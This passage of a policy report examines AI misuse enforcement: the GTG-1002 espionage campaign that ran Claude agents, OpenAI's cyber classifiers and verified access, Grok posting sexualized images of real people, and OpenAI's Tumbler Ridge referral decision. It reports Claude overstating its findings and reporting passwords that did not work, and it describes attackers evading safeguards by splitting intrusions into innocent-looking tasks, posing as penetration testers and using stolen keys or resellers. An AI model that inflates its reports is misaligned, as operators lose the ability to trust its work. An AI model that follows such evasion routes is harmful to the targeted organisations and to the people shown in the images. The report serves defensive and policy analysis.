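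The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The group's software split each operation into small technical tasks, such as listing the services on a network or sorting the contents of a database, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for genuine security companies and to be testing defences.

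Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as starting a break-in, using stolen passwords and settling which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the campaign sent several requests per second.

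This sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Over the next ten days, the company traced the group's accounts, banned them as it found them, warned affected organisations and gave information to the authorities. The bans cut the campaign short but didn't prevent it. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

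Claude often overstated what it had found, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

### Doubts about the evidence

Critics attacked the report within days. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Another critic complained that Anthropic had advertised what its AI could do for intruders while giving defenders little to use. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* report that others doubted the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed.

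The complaints about evidence are largely fair. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. It based the 80% to 90% estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, without defining a unit of work. Claude's share would look much smaller if it were measured by important decisions instead of requests. LeCun's charge about motive is weaker, since Anthropic didn't use the report to ask for limits on open models.

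Anthropic later addressed part of the criticism in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which includes technical traces for several groups. Later attacks have also made the claim of autonomy much easier to believe. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

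### Why one request is not enough

The same code can test a company's defences or break through them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could lead to a repair or an attack. The generated code doesn't show who owns the system it will run against, or whether the owner has agreed. Harmful requests are easier to identify in the Constitutional Classifiers' case because few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with chemical weapons, whereas many security testers are paid to break into computers.

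Looking at many requests together gives a company more to go on. Suppose, as an invented example, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request. After n different requests, each equally telling and independent of the others,

odds that the account belongs to an attacker = (1 / 100,000) × 3ⁿ

The probability is only 3 in 100,000 after one such request, far too low to justify a block. It rises to about 37% after ten, which is more than enough to justify an investigation.

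This calculation compares attackers with all other users, most of whom never do security work. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, make the same requests as attackers. If attackers are compared only with these testers, the factor of three falls to about one, and ten requests are no more useful than one for telling the two groups apart. An investigator then needs facts from outside the code, such as whether there is a contract with the target's owner. The number of targets also helps, since a tester would rarely have permission to break into companies and government agencies in several countries at once.

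### Judging the whole account

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). It summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summaries, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which yielded 13,873 observations. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, and 69% had sought help building malware or other tools for attacks.

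Anthropic then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero under such a formula, even though a company wants to catch this kind of user early. The drawback of adding is that the score can't be read as the chance that an attack will succeed.

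GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but a list of its techniques wouldn't have made it stand out. It used 30, compared with 16 for the median account, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of different techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, which explains about 7% of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 was unusual because its software combined the techniques into one operation that ran largely by itself. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for that kind of coordination, so a summary that only lists techniques can miss it, as can a check on single messages. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect such multistep activity directly.

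The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their sample also included only accounts that Anthropic had already banned and that had enough detail to analyse. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how many attackers the company missed or how many innocent users it banned, the two error rates that would help evaluate account-level enforcement.

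AI companies discover some cases only because an outsider notices them. Anthropic found an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Much of the account's output looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so checking articles one at a time would have revealed little. Anthropic also shares its own findings with authorities, industry partners and, in some cases, other AI companies. Sharing helps because an attacker can use several companies' models for different parts of one operation, and each company can see only the part that uses its own models.

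### Classifiers for cyberattack requests

Some requests are harmful enough to block without knowing more about the user. Anthropic automatically blocks prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, on its most capable models, according to Guru and colleagues. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, it uses a Cyber Verification Program that lets professional defenders continue.

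OpenAI took a milder approach when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. If a classifier flagged a request as suspicious, the software sent it to GPT-5.2, which is less capable of cyberattacks. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that repeated flags could lead to measures against the whole account. Rerouting is easier on wrongly flagged users than a refusal because they still get an answer, but it can be harder to notice. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool told users when it happened, though OpenAI promised to add the message to its other products within days.

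OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* warns that the system may reroute legitimate security work to a weaker model. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that doesn't give the false positive rate for the people most likely to be flagged. If security work made up 1% of all traffic, and the classifier rerouted 0.2% of traffic, all of it security work, a fifth of security requests would go to the weaker model. When OpenAI launched its verification scheme, it acknowledged that earlier restrictions had caused friction for people working in good faith.

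Users whose accounts OpenAI had restricted could regain access to the stronger model by verifying themselves. Since that doesn't suit everyone, OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. Request-level checks are fairer to a researcher who makes a few odd requests, but used alone they would bring back the weakness that GTG-1002 exploited. A sensible compromise is for platforms to choose their immediate response based on the request and use the account's history to decide whether to investigate.

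According to a summary by the AI security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI checks GPT-5.6 conversations about cybersecurity and biology with a two-stage cascade like Anthropic's, and acts against users for their behaviour over time. It also reserves the most sensitive capabilities for people it has vetted.

### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

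By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a program that demonstrates a published software flaw. An ordinary user gets a refusal or a harmless alternative, such as a tool that checks whether software is out of date. A verified defender gets the program. If the defender asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group under stronger checks, complies.

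Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports OpenAI figures for the later GPT-5.6 family. On one set of prompts, the share of requests completed ranged from 1.5% to 95.0%, depending on the model version and the account's level of access. A single refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of what any particular user can do with the model.

Verifying who a user is doesn't establish that a target's owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI tells developers that approval governs access to the model, not the scope of a job, so they still have to check sensitive tool calls against the agreed terms.

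A verified account is also worth more to a thief. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security. It may also limit access for customers whose data it doesn't keep, or who reach the model through another company's platform, because it has less information about who is asking and why. Limiting access when data isn't kept is awkward for security teams, who often have good reasons not to leave details of a client's weaknesses with an outside company.

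Wrongly approving a request can do more harm as models become more capable. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections for the release because Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

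### From a state group to lone activists

By September 2026, Anthropic had found GTG-1002's methods in use among every class of attacker it investigated. Free software now provides much of what the group had to build for itself. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates.

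All the malicious cyber operations in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. This suggests that the safeguards deter attackers, though it may also mean that attackers simply move to a less protected model. Anthropic saw such a move in a related kind of abuse. Employees of the Chinese company Zhipu, who were trying to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, gave up on Fable and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker.

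Attackers can also avoid having an account in their own name. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed for testing defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Johnson quotes the agency. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that one such program was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

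Each route leaves an AI company with less to enforce against:

| How an attacker reaches a model | What the company that made it can see | What a ban achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | All the attacker's requests on that account | The attacker has to open another account |
| Stolen key | The attacker's requests mixed with the owner's | It cuts off the victim as well |
| Reseller | Many customers' requests, spread over many accounts | The reseller replaces the account |
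| Open model on the attacker's own computer | Nothing | There is no account to ban |

### Stolen keys and resold access

An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a model at the account owner's expense. An attacker who steals one can use the model for free, sell the key, and hide their identity, because the requests appear to come from the owner. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In another case, criminals used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers' systems, not its own.

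Suspending the owner's whole account in such a case would punish a victim, as it would after a prompt injection. A better response is to cancel the stolen key and warn the owner. To do that, the company has to notice that two people are using one account, which is harder if the owner's software already sends thousands of varied requests a day.

A reseller creates the opposite problem by spreading one customer's activity across many accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The network relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, an average of about 56 per account, or fewer than six a day. An attacker could hide in the same way by buying access to such a network, though this case was not a hacking campaign. Even a well-written summary of so few requests would show little.

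Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against those accounts together. If it detects signs of resale, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Even a large ban may not stop the activity for long. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it links to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Identity checks should make replacing accounts more expensive, but a criminal group described in Anthropic's report had used automation to get past the identity checks of other online services.

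### Open models

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run it on their own computer, where its developer can't read the requests, add a classifier or close an account. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, says the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome. A company that rents out computers to run open models can still set rules and ban customers, but an attacker with enough hardware doesn't need to rent.

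Stricter enforcement by Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore move some attackers to open models without stopping them. Enforcement is still worthwhile if those models are less capable, because the attackers then fail more often or need more skill. This benefit shrinks as open models improve, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. That strengthens the case for verified access, since refusing to help honest defenders doesn't stop an attacker who has a capable open model.

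Much of the remaining defence is up to the organisations under attack. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attackers' software also tries so many things so quickly that defenders can easily detect it, although the agency warns that future versions may be harder to detect.

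## Generated images and documents: Grok on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had an account on the social network X, which xAI also owned. The account answered users' requests and altered photos. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photos, and it posted the results for anyone to see. Users asked for these sexualized pictures of real people in public, whereas the group that misused Claude Code had made each request look like ordinary work.

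*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok's X account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

xAI's response was hard to identify. When a chatbot posts under the product's name, readers can't easily tell a company statement from text that a user requested. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 3 January 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account about fixing "lapses in safeguards". But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that an apology attributed to Grok had come from a user's request, not from xAI.

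### What the counts measured

Outsiders could count the images because Grok's account posted them publicly. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of them, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images and labelled 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Computer Weekly reports a third count, by the research group AI Forensics, of posts that mentioned Grok.

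| Count by | Material | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of all images posted |
| CCDH | 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothes, including swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53%, of which 81% showed people who appeared to be women |

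The CCDH's figure of 3 million is higher than the 1.8 million estimate at least partly because it also counted images of men and children. Neither figure measures how many images were made without consent. The CCDH's definition would include Musk's picture of himself, for example. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the prompts, the original photos or whether anyone had consented.

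The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000 over eleven days. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be appalling. Some later accounts call all of these images child sexual abuse material, but the CCDH's definition includes swimwear, which makes it wider than most legal definitions.

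### Two restrictions and what still worked

On 8 January X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but a payment requirement doesn't filter prompts or images by content. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives 14 January as the date X added technical limits on undressing people. X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

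Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Nobody outside the company can count those images, so the drop on X doesn't show how far the total fell.

On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even where X had removed the post, the image was still available at its own web address. A platform therefore has to delete the stored file as well as the post.

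### Author, publisher and an absent victim

A social network usually moderates content that other people made. With Grok, one corporate group supplied the model, the account that posted its images and the network that spread them. The group could have checked the request and the photo before generation, the finished picture before posting, and the post afterwards. Checking the finished picture matters most if users reword their requests, because a nude image looks the same however someone asked for it.

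Many agent checks are unreliable because harm is rare, but here it was common. The invented check from the start of this report misses 10% of harmful cases and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. If 41% of images were sexualized, more than 99% of its blocks would have been correct. It would still have let through about 180,000 of the 1.8 million sexualized images, so a company would also need to train the model to refuse and limit how many images each user can make.

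Consent is much harder to check than nudity, though it is irrelevant for sexual images of children. A woman editing her own holiday photo and a stranger editing the same photo can send identical requests. The company can demand proof of consent or refuse such edits for everyone, as X eventually did for edits showing people in revealing clothes. Refusing everyone blocks some harmless requests, but that seems minor compared with the harm to people who never agreed.

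The victim in the photo also takes no part in the exchange and may never see the output. One woman posted "Immediately delete this" on 5 January about an image of herself, but it was already public. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found X's reporting system inadequate for deepfakes made without consent. A better reporting system would help with posts, but people can't report private images they don't know exist.

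### Where each law begins

Laws written for posts generally apply once other people can see an image. Some newer ones apply earlier:

| Law | Image posted on X | Private image from a chatbot | The user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Covered if illegal | Covered only if pornographic, shareable with other users or produced through a web search | Not covered |
| UK criminal law since February 2026 | Sharing without consent is a crime | Creating it without consent is a crime | Requesting it without consent is a crime |
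| EU Digital Services Act | Covered by X's duty to manage risks | Unsettled for Grok's app and website | No direct rule |
| EU AI Act since December 2026 | Ban applies to the system that made it | Ban applies to the system that made it | Ban applies to professional users who seek such images |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing without consent is a crime | Covered once someone publishes it or threatens to | Not covered |

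**United Kingdom.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires services on which users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Those duties cover what appeared on X. But Ofcom explained in a February 2026 update that the Act doesn't regulate a chatbot that serves one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't generate pornography. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rule requiring pornographic services to check users' ages.

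Criminal law now fills part of this gap. Since 6 February it has been illegal to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, so a user can break the law before anything appears online. The law puts the user at risk of prosecution but doesn't require a chatbot's maker to check requests. Ofcom said wider powers over chatbots were a matter for the government and Parliament, and that the government had promised to look at the question.

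Besides using information from X, Ofcom planned to audit X and Grok in February and March with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography meant for adults, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content to move faster. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block the site. In September, Ofcom also warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images, which again concerns sharing and not generation.

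**European Union.** On 26 January the European Commission opened its own case into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, traces the case to two articles of the Digital Services Act that require the largest platforms to manage the risks their services create. The Act thus applies to Grok through X, much as it applies to ChatGPT through its search function.

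That approach depends on which services count as part of the platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should say clearly that platforms can't leave such services out of their reports. This argument is persuasive for the Grok account, which exists only on X, but less clearly so for the separate app. As of 3 December the Commission had not decided the case.

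The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover a private output until someone shares it or threatens to. Its criminal ban is aimed at a person who knowingly publishes an image, so it doesn't clearly cover the Grok case, in which a user asked for each image but the company's account posted it.

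The US government was among those that opened investigations in January, according to Conger and colleagues. Vergnolle cites a legal complaint alleging that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". Such a claim could in principle also cover images that users keep private, since the fault would lie in the system's design rather than in the posting.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

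The EU has gone furthest in regulating generation itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the AI Act to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, and a system can break it even if nobody publishes the images.

The ban covers tools intended for this purpose. It also covers a general image model if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. After January 2026, a company offering photo editing would struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable. The regulation's preamble lists suitable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports, but sets no limit on how often they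 may fail. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, so regulators and courts will have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

The ban also covers less than the public objected to. For adults, it covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes partly nude images that show neither. A picture that puts a woman in a bikini against her will would normally fall outside the ban, and such pictures were a large part of what users requested from Grok. The AI Act also exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes, so criminal law has to deal with them.

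Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still available on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Availability on the first day is little evidence of how the ban will work in the long run, but it shows that the operators saw no need to leave in advance.

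Regulators can also put pressure on the companies these sites depend on. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. There is some reason to expect results, since Mr. Deepfakes, a site for fake sexual videos of real people, closed in May 2025 after losing an essential service provider, according to Gao and colleagues. They call it the largest site for AI-generated pornography, and Conger and colleagues report that it hosted 43,000 such videos at its peak in 2023.

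### Receipts, identity papers and marks of origin

A false document is harder to recognise than a nude image because it may look ordinary. Someone could send a bookkeeper a generated receipt for a repair that never took place, but the same image could also be a film prop or an exercise for trainee accountants. A usage rule against fraud forbids the first use and allows the others, but checking the image alone doesn't reveal which use is intended. An AI company can reasonably refuse to generate imitation passports because few people need them, but refusing every receipt and invoice would block a lot of honest office work.

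Provenance marks are software-readable signals that record how a file was made, and they move part of the checking to the person who receives it. Content Credentials, an industry system, attaches information about a file's origin, while a watermark hides a signal in the content itself. The AI Act now requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that providers of systems on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. The marks must be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the original material substantially unchanged.

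The absence of a mark is no evidence that a receipt is real, because marks are easy to lose and forgers can avoid them. A screenshot or a photo of a printed page doesn't keep the metadata attached to the original file. Watermarks can survive more handling, but heavy editing may damage them. A forger can also use an open model with marking switched off, or ordinary editing software that doesn't add marks.

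A mark's presence doesn't prove fraud either. An honest plumber might use AI to lay out an invoice, and the file would carry the same mark as a forged one. Marks help even less with sexualized images, because the person shown would object even if viewers knew the image was fake.

Visible labels on posts have similar limits. Gao and colleagues examined the rules of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content, often by requiring users to disclose it. They cite research in which labels sometimes helped people recognise misleading material and sometimes made them worse at it. A fake receipt usually arrives by email, where no platform will label it, so the bookkeeper would do better to ask whoever ordered the repair whether the plumber came.

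## When private prompts suggest a danger to others: OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations involved gun violence, and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same user, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were two members of her family, and five students and an educational assistant at her former school.

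Anyone on X could see Grok's pictures and complain about them, but only OpenAI and the user could read these conversations, so only OpenAI could decide whether they amounted to a warning. After the attack, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) information about the suspect's ChatGPT use, according to a company statement in The Republic. The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days later, from news reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Provincial officials then questioned why OpenAI hadn't mentioned the flagged chats when it met them the day after the attack, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*.

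### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a private conversation can reach the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, gave its account of the June 2025 case in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

| Step | How it works now | The account banned in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists look for signs of a violation | The software flagged the account |
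| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and patterns over time | Staff considered both a ban and a referral |
| Ban | OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's others and tries to stop new ones | OpenAI closed the account but missed a second one |
| Deeper investigation | For a small number of serious cases, staff assess the risk using structured criteria | About a dozen employees debated telling the police, according to the Wall Street Journal |
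| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others | OpenAI made no referral |

In most of the cases so far, a check missed something harmful. Here the software flagged the right account and people read the flagged material, so a more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome in June 2025. That depended on the threshold for a referral and the people who applied it.

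O'Leary wrote that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold at the time. How OpenAI reached that decision is disputed. The educational assistant's husband alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's investigations team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company twice rejected the recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). British Columbia alleges in its own suit that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. OpenAI denies that Altman took part or that the company was protecting its valuation or public image. No court has ruled on these claims.

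### A lower threshold

OpenAI had already published a rule on referrals in an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". It did not refer cases of self-harm, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI relaxed its criteria "several months" before late February 2026, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider the danger imminent. The April post also drops the word "may" and says that OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk.

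O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. This is a significant admission because OpenAI would be judging the same conversations under a different rule. The timing suggests that OpenAI relaxed the rule before the attack. The letter doesn't mention any review of earlier bans under the new criteria. Such a review could have brought this account back to staff's attention in time to act.

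The harder test of the new criteria is how many people other than the shooter they lead OpenAI to report to the police, and how many of those people were dangerous, since it is easy to say after a shooting that one would report the person responsible.

Other companies' policies also tend to permit disclosure rather than require it, which leaves the company to decide when a danger is serious enough to report. Google's long-standing policy on government requests lets it give an agency information if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention. Anthropic shares findings about cyberattackers with the authorities, as it did after the espionage campaign.

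### What Canadian authorities and an American court have done

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February and said he was disappointed that they had presented no substantial new safety measures. He said Canadians expect companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026). In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that OpenAI's software uses to flag possible violence.

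Meanwhile, in May, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones reported that ChatGPT had broken privacy laws. Their concerns centred on personal data used to train the models, and the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, called the duty to disclose information "a separate issue", according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. Mondaq's *Canadian privacy regulators publish findings and guidance on OpenAI privacy compliance* notes that the federal government's AI strategy, released soon afterwards, made no immediate legislative demands. At that point, Canada was still relying on promises from OpenAI rather than a rule of its own.

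Much of the dispute has since moved to federal court in California. The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports suits by seven families. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed more on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the province wants money for recovery, including a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the province wins that order, a judge in San Francisco could set part of the referral policy for ChatGPT users elsewhere.

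OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, and a hearing is due on 11 February 2027. Altman had apologised to the town in the spring, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", but the company can still argue that the law didn't require it to do so.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the attacker's conversations wholly secret. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling concerned court records and doesn't settle how the Act treats chatbots in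 general. But if other courts find that the Act doesn't apply, users will have less legal protection for what they tell a chatbot than for what they write in an email.

### Whether reading a warning creates a duty

The case for a duty to warn starts from what OpenAI already does. Its staff review flagged conversations, and in June 2025 the company was sure enough of a violation to close the account. Passing on a warning would have taken little effort, and nobody else could have done it. Banning a user protects the company's service but not the people the user may hurt.

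OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously endangers. The state later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

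There are good reasons not to apply this duty unchanged to a chatbot company. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and has perhaps a few dozen patients. A reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users, and often has to guess whether a violent scene is fiction, a fantasy or a plan.

Even a therapist's duty might not have applied in June 2025, because the conversations up to then may not have identified a victim to warn. OpenAI says in its motion that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. This argument is weaker for the months before the attack, because the husband alleges in his complaint that the shooter had discussed planning with ChatGPT and was still using it on the day of the shooting.

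OpenAI's current criteria are broader than the duty it denies having, since they don't require a named target. But a company can change its own criteria at any time, and a victim can't sue to enforce them. The lawsuits would replace that discretion with a legal obligation.

Such an obligation could also discourage companies from looking for warnings. If OpenAI were liable for every warning its staff had read, it could reduce its risk by reading fewer conversations or by sending every doubtful case to the police. A duty to take reasonable care over both detection and referral would avoid rewarding companies for not looking, but courts would have to decide how much scanning of private conversations is reasonable.

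OpenAI faces a similar claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues there that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI staff had discussed the user.

### Privacy and people who need help

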